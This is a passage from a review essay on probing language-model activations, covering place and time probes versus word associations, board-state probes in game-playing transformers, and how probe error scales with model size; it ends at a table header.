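where $P_{ij}$ is how often the two words occur near each other and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their overall frequencies. The quantity is positive when the words keep company more than chance would suggest. Suppose that for places, or for years, it depends only on the distance between the two. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced points on a line or grid that wraps around, the main directions of variation in the embedding are then waves. The first ones vary slowly across the map or timeline, and later ones vary faster.

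A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, which is how a Fourier series works, and a coordinate is a straight line. A linear probe only has to find the weights. If it uses the $r$ strongest components, its squared error, as a share of the coordinate's variance, shrinks roughly as

$$\varepsilon^2(r) \sim r^{-1/D},$$

with $D=1$ for a timeline and $D=2$ for a map. Years in embeddings trained on Wikipedia followed the predicted rate, and the leading components for US states looked similar in word embeddings, in a language model and in the theory.

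The geometry does not depend on text that mentions two places or dates together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between month names from the statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order, because the use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the seasons. Barenholtz found similar clues for places, with the GloVe vectors of eastern places closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and those of western places closer to "purdue" and "ucla".

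This result complicates Gurnee and Tegmark's choice between "statistics" and "a map", because under the theory, co-occurrence statistics produce a map-like arrangement. Even if associations support the decoding, the arrangement may still be like a map, depending on how fine-grained it is.

### Countries and centuries

World coordinates are a poor test of fineness, because most of their variance lies between countries. The share that lies between groups is

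$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of places in country $g$, $\bar y_g$ their average latitude and $\bar y$ the average over all places. It comes to 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. This is why guessing the average of each place's true country is enough to outscore Llama-2-70B. Someone who already had every country right could gain at most 0.04 from a perfect map of its interior. For year of death the groups are centuries and $\eta^2$ is 0.996, which leaves almost nothing for order within a century.

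To measure directly how well the predictions captured differences in location within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. A representation that contained only country membership would score zero.

| Representation | Within-country correlation (latitude, longitude) | Within-century correlation |
|---|---|---|
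| GloVe | 0.06, 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20, 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35, 0.23 | 0.12 |

The language models do better than GloVe here, but none of the three does well. Differences among Llama's predictions within a country add more error than information. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, $R^2$ for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

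These correlations understate what the activations contain, because the probe's weights mostly serve to tell countries apart. Barenholtz therefore removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country label, and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its overall $R^2$ was about zero, as expected, but its within-country correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama and 0.47 and 0.49 for Pythia. The activations thus contain a moderately good map inside countries that the ordinary probe mostly misses. Llama's lead over Pythia also shrank, from 0.15 to 0.08 for latitude and from 0.11 to 0.04 for longitude, so comparing model sizes by the ordinary probe's within-country correlations could overstate the difference.

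Word associations also provide part of this finer order. Removing whatever GloVe could predict beyond country membership lowered Llama's correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

Results were worst when whole continents were held out. For latitude and longitude, $R^2$ was −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, −0.03 and −0.68 with the entity vectors, and −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2-7B. With the Americas held out, the Llama probe's median error in longitude was 152 degrees. This is weaker evidence against a map than it looks, because the probe could fail even if the model had a good but curved map. Few places outside the Americas share their longitudes, so the probe has to extrapolate, and the predictions of a sum of waves fitted to one part of the globe can be far off in another.

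Language models and static vectors differ more clearly in how well time can be decoded from them. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn. The pooled $R^2$ was low for the language models, at 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for the static vectors, at −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors. The entity vectors had matched Llama on the ordinary split, so equal scores there did not mean that the two generalise equally well.

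### Do larger models win because the probe has more inputs?

Larger models have wider activations, which could in theory account for the whole trend. Under Karkada and colleagues' formula, doubling the width, as from Llama-2-7B to 70B, would cut the unexplained variance of a map by 29% if every extra dimension counted as another useful component. The actual drop on world places was 25%.

Barenholtz's compression of activations from 4,096 dimensions to 300 suggests that the real effect is far smaller. For Llama-2-7B, keeping only the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) lowered $R^2$ by just 0.02 for latitude, 0.01 for longitude and 0.02 for year of death. Increasing the width nearly fourteenfold, from 300 back to 4,096, therefore removes 8 to 14% of the unexplained variance in coordinates. If that rate continued, one further doubling would remove only 2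 to 4%, a small part of the 25%.

The extra dimensions matter more for fine detail. Using only 300 components lowered Llama's within-country correlation for latitude from 0.35 to 0.29. Comparing model sizes on that measure would require using the same number of components for each. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted $R^2$ against the number of components for all three Llama-2 sizes, but only for overall position.

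A different control, in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), cannot show whether extra dimensions alone explain the advantage of larger models. Godey et al. doubled the width by joining each activation to a copy of itself, saw slightly worse scores, and concluded that dimensionality alone was not the explanation. But a copy gives a linear probe no new directions to use. Ridge regression splits each weight equally between the original and the copy, which has the same effect as halving the penalty $\lambda$, so the result would have been much the same whether or not real extra width helps.

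### Control tasks and untrained networks

Probing static word vectors shows what can be decoded without a language model, and control tasks with random labels show how much the probe memorises. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They call the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random labels *selectivity*. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points.

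Ranking representations by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). The ranking of two model sizes could reverse in the same way if names were easier to memorise from one model's activations.

The choice of what to randomise matters a great deal for coordinates. Liétard and colleagues shuffled coordinates among all cities, which is an easy control to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, rejects shuffling because it destroys spatial smoothness, so every smooth variable passes the test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly criticises random word labels, because predicting them can be a trivial task that doesn't resemble language.

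A better control for geography would assign the same random location to every place in a country. A probe could then succeed only by identifying each place's country and memorising that country's assigned location. If larger models improved as much on this task as on real coordinates, the improvement would come from better recognition of countries. A second control would shuffle the real coordinates among places in the same country, which preserves information about the country but removes the spatial arrangement of places within it.

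*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies both designs to a different problem, using positions in a chain of reasoning instead of countries. Its probes beat the shuffled-within-position control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position. No one appears to have run the country version on the place data.

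*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the untrained-network baseline to the world places with Pythia-160M, the smallest model in Gurnee and Tegmark's study. It compares the trained model with 100 versions that have the same token embeddings but random weights in every later layer. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, and the trained layers did only slightly better. This small difference is statistically overwhelming, at about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores, because those scores barely vary.

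The trained layers contribute much more in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, as Barenholtz's scores at the token embeddings showed. Those scores were based on only the last token of each name, but averaging the embeddings of all its tokens barely raises them, to 0.52 and 0.53 for latitude. Better token embeddings therefore don't explain these models' higher scores, even if much of what the layers add is which country a place is in.

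### The missing measurement

Neither side of this argument has properly tested the largest models. Barenholtz's largest is Llama-2-7B, which the study lists as a limitation because the strongest claims concern much bigger models. The study concludes only that decoding accuracy alone can't distinguish a map from associations, not that language models have no map. The comparison doesn't cover causal findings, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on individual neurons, because static word vectors produce no output for an experimenter to change.

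To show whether scale improves the map, researchers would need to measure how well probes recover the order of places within countries, and of people within centuries, across a full range of model sizes in one family. They should use the same number of components for every size and train the probe after removing country or century membership. If the within-country correlation stayed flat while $R^2$ rose, the published trend would show only that larger models are better at sorting places into countries. If the correlation also rose, larger models would have a finer map, though possibly one built from richer associations.

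No one appears to have published how probe errors within countries and between countries each change with model size. Godey and colleagues come closest, though they did not separate the two. They probed for the locations of the world places in models from many families, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Llama-2, and found that $R^2$ rises consistently with size. In the Pythia family, the error fell on every continent, but it fell proportionally less in the countries where it was largest, so it became more unequal between countries.

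Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset offers partial evidence that some of the improvement is finer than country level, since $R^2$ still rose with model size when all the places were in one country. However, this rise could come from associating places with states, just as the improvement in the world data could come from associating them with countries. The nearly constant error on unseen states across model sizes is consistent with that explanation.

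The other substitute uses models' answers instead of their activations. In *GPSBench*, the share of coordinates that Qwen3 matched to the right province rose from 35.2% at 30B to 52.5% at 235B, a bigger gain than for countries. GPT-4.1 scored 61.7% on provinces, compared with 49.1% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but their country scores were closer, at 85.4% and 82.1%. Country scores had less room to rise, and OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of its models, so these results only weakly suggest that the accuracy of a within-country probe would rise with scale.

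## Does a larger network hold a more accurate board state?

Probes recover the board more accurately from larger networks trained on board games, mainly because those networks have more layers. The size comparisons stop at 50 million parameters, and probe accuracy on the best of these networks is already above 99%, which leaves less than one percentage point for improvement.

Games offer a cleaner test than place names. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess because the rules determine the exact board state after every move. Researchers train a transformer from scratch only on lists of moves, then probe its activations for the contents of each square. Associations between ordinary words can't explain a probe's success, although simpler regularities in the moves might.

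### Why the first linear probes failed

The best-studied case is OthelloGPT, a network with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly give the current colours.

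Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built OthelloGPT, could decode the colours of the pieces with a probe that had a hidden layer but not with a linear one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the linear probe's failure to the labels. Their linear probe was at most 75.0% accurate at any layer when it classified squares as black, white or empty. Accuracy reached 99.6% when they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move.

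The choice of labels matters because a linear probe may be able to read whether a disc belongs to the player to move but not whether it is black or white. Let $s$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc's colour is then the product $c = sm$, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the activations contain $s$ and $m$ along separate directions. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, $as + bm + d$. This gives $d+(a+b)$ and $d-(a+b)$ for the two ways a disc can be black, and $d+(a-b)$ and $d-(a-b)$ for the two ways it can be white. Both pairs average to $d$, so no weights can put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. A probe with a hidden layer can separate them because it can compute the product.

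The 75% is close to what a probe could get by finding the empty squares and guessing the colours of the rest. On average over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so guessing would bring the total to 73%. Garg used a stricter baseline, which predicts the board from where discs were placed, ignoring flips. Garg's figures imply that this baseline scores about 80% on black and white labels, while Garg's own linear probe scored 74.5%. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the linear probe scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A study of model size that used only the colour labels would probably have found that accuracy stayed near 75% at every size.

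### More layers, better boards

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained five Othello networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). The smallest, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move 94.9% of the time, and the other four did so 98.6% to 99.9% of the time.

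In the eight-layer network, the accuracy of the mine-and-yours probe rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% after the sixth. Accuracy at a given layer was similar in every network that had it. A one-layer network therefore reaches only roughly 91%, and deeper networks improve on that in their later layers.

Two other studies varied network depth, one in checkers and one in chess. Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, trained networks on 22,607 human checkers games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used 16 million human chess games. The checkers probes assign one of three classes to each of the 32 squares in play. The chess probes assign one of 13 classes to each of the 64 squares, with one class for each type of piece on each side and one for an empty square.

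| Game | Layers | Parameters | Best probe accuracy | Layer where it occurs | Best accuracy, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1 | 3.2M | 72.6% | 1 | 76.1% |
| Checkers | 2 | 6.3M | 79.2% | 2 | 76.4% |
| Checkers | 4 | 12.6M | 80.0% | 4 | 76.1% |
| Checkers | 8 | 25M | 86.6% | 7 | 75.7% |
| Chess | 8 | 25M | 99.1% | 6 | 75.0% |
| Chess | 16 | 50M | 99.6% | 12 | 74.7% |

All six networks have activations 512 numbers wide, so the larger networks' higher probe accuracy does not come from giving the probe more inputs. The untrained baselines are high because so many squares are empty. Probe accuracy for the one-layer checkers network is lower than with random weights, and for the two- and four-layer networks it is only 3 to 4 points higher.

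In checkers, as in Othello, the improvement comes from the added layers. After the second layer, accuracy was similar in all three networks, at 79.2% with two layers, 78.4% with four and 80.2% with eight.

In chess, by contrast, the 16-layer network did not match the 8-layer network's accuracy at layer 6 until about layer 12, so a comparison at layer 6 would have ranked the larger network lower. Accuracy peaks three-quarters of the way through both networks. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board state as early as possible, to leave more layers for choosing a move, but the deeper network spread the computation over twice as many layers. With only two chess networks, it is hard to tell how general this is.

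### Boards that can be decoded but are not used

OthelloGPT uses its internal board state to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues shifted the network's activations along the probe's directions, for example to turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", and compared its top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The shift reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10.

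Karvonen did a similar test in chess. He found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, and sampled new moves. Without the subtraction, about 41% of moves were legal on a board without the piece, since the network often moved that piece. With it, 90.4% were legal for the 8-layer network and 92.0% for the 16-layer network. Both networks therefore use their internal board state to about the same extent.

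Hazineh and colleagues found a different result in their smallest networks. They took two possible moves from the same position, changed the activations for one so that the probe would decode the board produced by the other, and checked whether the network's scores for the next move changed to match. The scores did not change to match in the one-layer networks, even though a probe could decode the board. They did in the four-layer network with one head, much as in the eight-layer network.

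This board is clearly decodable but unused. That is weaker evidence about size than it seems, because a one-layer network has no later layer that could use the board. The probe reads the output of the only layer, and little more than a weighted sum then turns that output into scores for each move. A move's legality depends on combinations of squares, which a weighted sum of their contents can't capture. The same happens at the end of larger networks. Hazineh and colleagues' changes had no effect in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, where probe accuracy was near its peak. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the eight-layer chess network, 85.5% of moves were legal after editing the fifth layer and 42.5% after editing the last, hardly more than with no edit.

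The location of the probe also limits what *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) can establish about its chess networks of 86 million parameters. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer and concluded that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the networks. In one experiment, they trained some networks to predict the board as well as the next move. An adversary then played legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. For networks trained on 10 million random games, the extra objective raised probe accuracy from 95.5% to 100.0%, but the adversary still forced an illegal move in 45% of games, the same rate as without it. The perfect board in the last layer did not help, perhaps because it came too late in the network for any computation to use it.

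Errors in the decoded board also explain few of the illegal moves. Another adversary tried to make the probe misread the board. In games against it, only 14% of the illegal moves by the ordinary network trained on those 10 million games would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded.

Even OthelloGPT seems to have ways of finding legal moves without computing the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may suffice. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) also cites a result by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. That network could predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. Cao and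 colleagues conclude that a network can rely on memorised patterns in move sequences even when its board decoding and legal play are near-perfect.

Among the checkers networks, higher probe accuracy did not mean more legal play. By the end of training, the four-layer and eight-layer networks both generated only legal games, although their best probes scored 80.0% and 86.6%. Memorisation may have helped, because training was long enough to show each game to a network more than 2,000 times. An eight-layer network trained on random games had the highest probe accuracy, 87.2%, but produced very few legal moves.

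### The ceiling at 100%

Karvonen's two chess networks differ by only half a percentage point in probe accuracy, but the larger one is clearly the better player. Against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, the 8-layer network scored 46% and the 16-layer network 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Because the larger network's probe accuracy is already 99.6%, even a much stronger network could improve on it by at most 0.4 points. Plotting probe error, the quantity used in power-law fits, makes the difference easier to see because the error falls by more than half, from 0.9% to 0.4%.

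Accuracy per square also makes the boards look better than they are. If a probe is right on 99% of squares and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 64 right is

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53 .$$

The same calculation gives a different picture of the networks above.

| Network | Accuracy per square | Wrong squares per board | Boards with no errors, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
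| Othello, 8 layers, after layer 1 | 90.8% | 5.9 | 0.2% |
| Othello, 8 layers, after layer 4 | 98.3% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Chess, 8 layers | 99.1% | 0.6 | 56% |
| Chess, 16 layers | 99.6% | 0.3 | 77% |

On this estimate, the half-point gap in per-square accuracy between the chess networks becomes a 21-point gap in the share of boards with every square correct. The one-layer Othello network, at roughly 91% per square, would almost never have every square correct, yet it plays legal moves about 95% of the time.

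Errors on different squares may not be independent. At 99% accuracy per square, the share of perfect boards could be as low as 36%, if every faulty board had exactly one error, or as high as 99%, if the errors all fell on the same few boards. A reader commenting on Karvonen's earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, noted that its 99.2% accuracy per square was consistent with getting only 50% of positions right. Counting perfect boards directly would give the actual share, and that score would have more room to rise than per-square accuracy.

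Empty squares inflate the accuracy further, because they are easy to predict and become more common as a chess game goes on. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also report accuracy on only the squares that contain a piece or where the probe predicts one. For networks of one size trained on 0.5, 2 and 10 million random games, accuracy was 84%, 92% and 96% over all squares, and 60%, 79% and 88% on the restricted set. More training data makes the decoded board more accurate even at a fixed network size, and the improvement is clearer on the restricted set.

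Measures of play can hit a ceiling too. OthelloGPT almost always ranks a legal move first, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

### Larger and general-purpose models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven standard language models on Othello moves, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They did not probe individual squares at each size, so their results on board features and on moves measure different things.

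One study compared models' board features by fitting a linear map from one model's final activations to another's, then measuring the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the second model's own. On random games, with matched positions used to fit the map, average similarity ranged from 74% to 93%, where 100% means identical directions. The study presents this as evidence that the models learn similar boards, but the similarity could also come from other shared information about the moves, and the scores don't measure how accurate any board is. Similarity also did not clearly increase with model size. The highest score was between GPT-2 and BART, two of the smallest models, and the lowest was between LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

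Size did affect move errors within a model family. When small, medium and large versions of each model were trained on 20,000 games, the larger versions made fewer illegal moves. This pattern did not hold across families. With 20,000 random games, GPT-2 chose an illegal move 26.8% of the time and the larger Qwen2.5-7B 37.8%. With the full set of nearly 24 million random games, every model's error was below 0.1%, too low to show any effect of size. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, errors rose to between 2.8% and 5.5%, but GPT-2, at 5.2%, still did slightly better than LLaMA-2-7B, at 5.5%.

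No one appears to have published board probes for several sizes of one general-purpose family. The closest recent work, *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (Modenbach, 2026), probes two ordinary chat models with no extra training on chess. Modenbach gave them the moves of a game as text and trained 737 linear probes on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move has a knight on f3. The games were random, selected to balance yes and no answers. The median probe was right 96.6% of the time for Qwen2.5-32B and 88.7% for Mistral-Small-24B.

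The larger model did better, but the two models come from different companies and differ in much more than size. The text of a chess game also includes the square each piece moves to, so a probe could get some answers right by detecting which squares were mentioned recently. A baseline like Garg's, adapted to chess, would show how much of the 96.6% requires keeping track of the board.

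## Does probe error fall smoothly enough to extrapolate?

When a probe is trained on plenty of labelled examples to separate true statements from false ones, its error falls smoothly enough with model size to extrapolate. The errors for the smaller models in a family usually predict the error for the next larger one to within 0.02. The slope differs between families, however, and probes for several other variables show no such regularity.

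The evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who probed 20 base models, which are trained only to predict text and not yet tuned as assistants. The models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and belong to five families: Qwen2.5 in seven sizes, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 in four each, Ministral-3 in three and OLMo-3 in two. For each model, they trained probes with ten training-set sizes, from 32 to a million labels, and scored every probe on the same 36,000 unseen examples.

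The researchers built new datasets because the public ones were too easy. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. With just 32 labels, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.90 or more on half of them, which leaves little room for larger models to improve.

The new true and false statements come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A template turns each fact into a sentence, and the false version substitutes an answer that is true of somebody else. The facts cover 37 relations, such as birthplace or political party. The test statements use relations absent from the training set, so a probe can't succeed just by learning which birthplaces sound plausible. However, spelling patterns alone are enough to classify many of the test statements about given names. That helps the probe on every model, so it probably contributes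 little to the trend with model size.

Most of the results below come from a probe that reads all layers at every token and takes the highest smoothed score in the text. Wu and Wei also used a simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token.

### A straight line on logarithmic axes

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on Qwen2.5 falls from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. Wu and Wei describe the fall with a power law,

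$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The fit gives $A = 0.15$, which is the predicted error at 1B, and $\alpha = 0.22$, which sets the steepness. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log E = \log A - \alpha \log N$, a straight line. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22} = 0.86$, and none of the seven models is more than 0.012 from the fitted curve.

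The same trend flattens when plotted as AUROC, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. The fitted error falls from 0.147 at 1B to 0.094 at 8B and 0.060 at 64B, so AUROC gains 0.053 in the first step and only 0.034 in the second.

If the error had levelled off above zero as size increased, the curve would have flattened even on a log-log plot. Wu and Wei fitted two formulas that include such a limit and estimated it at zero on five of their six tasks and at most 0.002 on the other. But a limit must exist wherever some of the test labels are wrong, so the law can't hold at every size.

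The evidence from image models is mixed. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reported straight lines on log-log plots for linear classifiers on the activations of models trained on the same kind of data. But in an earlier study that Wu and Wei cite, Zhai and colleagues had to include a lower limit on error when fitting image-probe results against compute.

### Too few labels can look like a scale effect

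The power law describes the error that a probe reaches with ample labels, which can be called the model's floor. With fewer labels the error lies somewhere between the floor and 0.5, the error of random guessing. Wu and Wei write it as

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}},$$

where $D$ is the number of labels. The fraction at the end is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that the probe has yet to cover. It starts at 1 with no labels and shrinks towards 0. One constant, $B = 3{,}400$, serves all seven Qwen2.5 models.

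For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, the error floor is $0.15 \times 7.6^{-0.22} \approx 0.096$, or 0.404 below chance error. With 10,000 labels, $D\sqrt{N}$ is about 27,600, so the uncovered share of that distance is $3{,}400/31{,}000$, or about 0.11. The predicted error is therefore $0.096 + 0.404 \times 0.11 \approx 0.14$.

The measured error was somewhat higher. Wu and Wei estimated from the learning curve that the 7B model needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15. Across all 70 combinations of model and label count, the label law is typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115, which makes it much less accurate than the law for size alone.

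Probe error depends heavily on the number of labels. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the 0.5B model needed 8,200 labels for probe error to fall halfway from chance to its floor. The 72B model needed 240, even though its probe has 30 times as many weights to learn. The number of labels needed did not fall steadily with model size, since the 3B model needed 980 and the 7B model needed 2,100.

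The next table compares the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models at four label counts. The first three rows follow from the fitted floors and half-way points, and the last row is measured.

| Labels | AUROC at 0.5B | AUROC at 72B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

The measured effect of scale depends on the number of labels. It would look very large with 1,000 labels, but more than half of it would disappear with more labels, and with 32 labels there would be almost no effect. Probes on larger models need fewer labels, which is a real advantage but a different one from reaching a lower error floor. The 0.5B model's activations separate true from false fairly well, but 1,000 labels are too few to find the direction that separates them. The Llama-2 place and time probes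 used one fixed set of labels per dataset, so their trend could combine both advantages.

The choice of layer can exaggerate a trend in a similar way. With 100,000 labels, the best single layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through every Qwen2.5 model. Probing the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 at 0.5B but by only 0.018 at 72B. Always probing the last layer will therefore tend to overstate how much worse small models are.

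### How well do small models predict large ones?

Wu and Wei fitted the power law to the three or more smallest models of a family and predicted the error of the next size up. They repeated this for both probes on Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, and on five further tasks that involve sycophancy, policy violations and harmful requests. Of the 72 predictions, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. A straight line through the last two models, with plain error plotted against the logarithm of size, came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. On Qwen2.5, fitting the power law to six models instead of three raised the number of predictions within 0.02 from 7 of 12 to 10 of 12.

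A tolerance of 0.02 is generous for neighbouring models. On the true-or-false task, the fitted law gives an improvement of only 0.011 from 32B to 72B, so a forecast of no change would count as a success. Wu and Wei therefore also scored the predictions relative to the measured error. The power law's predictions were within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, against 49% for a forecast that repeats the previous model's error. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 8 to 39 points, so the law's advantage is real but could be small.

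Longer extrapolations are a better test, because the no-change forecast gets worse as the gap in model size grows. Wu and Wei used Qwen2.5 at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B to predict probe error in the four larger models, across 11 combinations of task and probe.

| Model predicted | Power law within 0.02 | No change from 3B within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| 14B | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 32B | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
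| 72B | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

The power law did no better than the no-change forecast at 7B, but it remained accurate over a 24-fold increase in model size, while the no-change forecast did not. This is the best available evidence that probe error can be extrapolated, but it comes from a single family, and the 11 combinations share the same seven models. A simpler method, a straight line through the logarithms of the errors at 1.5B and 3B, did nearly as well. For the two largest models, 59% of its predictions were within 0.02, compared with 68% for the power law. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the logarithm of the error.

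Predictions are much worse when labels are scarce. Across all label counts from 32 to a million, only 47% of the next-size predictions and 39% of the long-range predictions for the 32B and 72B models were within 0.02.

### Every family has its own slope

The error falls with size in all five families and on all six tasks, but at very different rates. The table shows the all-layer probe on true and false statements. The last column, calculated from the fitted slopes, gives the increase in parameters that would halve the error if the law continued to hold.

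| Family | Sizes | Largest model relative to smallest | Error after each doubling | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 times | × 0.76 | 6 times |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6 times | × 0.79 | 8 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 times | × 0.86 | 25 times |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4 times | × 0.89 | 54 times |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 4 times | × 0.93 | nearly 800 times |

Some of this variation may come from the narrow range of sizes in most families. Wu and Wei refitted the law to short runs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models. Pairs gave slopes $\alpha$ from −0.08 to 0.57, runs of three gave 0.10 to 0.28, and runs of four gave 0.17 to 0.25, against 0.22 for all seven. The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are within the range of Qwen2.5 runs that cover a similar spread of sizes, so those families might not differ from Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 do seem steeper. A forecaster has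 to probe about four sizes of a new family, spanning a factor of ten, to get a reliable slope. Llama-2's three sizes only just span that range.

Further training also shifts the curve. Alibaba released an assistant version of each size of Qwen2.5, and the laws fitted to the base models overestimated the assistant versions' error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. The slope barely changed (0.30 for the assistant versions, 0.27 for the base models), so a forecaster could refit the level using a few small assistant models.

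Probe error here also depends on the amount of pre-training, which may explain the gap between Llama-2 and Pythia on place and time. With the last-token probe, the error was 0.177 for an early checkpoint of OLMo-3-32B, 0.111 for the finished 7B model and 0.072 for the finished 32B model.

### Thresholds and moving baselines

The choice of score can create a jump as well as hide an improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how this can happen when a model's underlying score on each problem rises gradually with scale, but a benchmark reports only the share of problems on which the score exceeds a threshold. If many problems cross the threshold at about the same model size, the reported share jumps.

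*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026), the largest study of grammar probes, reports a score of this kind for 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Its probe is simpler than logistic regression. It subtracts the average activation for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, then classifies new sentences by which way their activations point along that difference. Li and Kim fitted the probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets that each target one grammatical construction.

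A probe counts as successful on a dataset if it is significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels and the gap is at least 5 percentage points. The share of successes ranges from 13.4% for Pythia-14M to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. On a dataset where shuffled labels give 50%, an improvement from 54% to 56% turns a failure into a success, but an improvement from 60% to 90% does not change the number of successes. Average accuracy also rises with model size, so the threshold does not account for the whole trend.

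The trend with model size is too loose for prediction. In a second experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes to one construction at a time and tested them on 40 constructions. Model size explained 59.0% of the variance between models in probe success at the end of the sentence, and 51.5% at the word where the grammar goes wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had the most successes at the end of the sentence, although the sample includes models of up to 14B. All the probes read the last layer, which puts small models at the greatest disadvantage in Wu and Wei's data, so even this trend may partly reflect which layer holds the information.

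A moving baseline can also make an uneven trend look steady. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained probes to predict, before a model answers, whether it will recall a fact such as a film's director. They counted a fact as known if most of the answer's classified tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions, and as forgotten if most were in the least likely 30% of the vocabulary. These are their test results for four sizes of Pythia.

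| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
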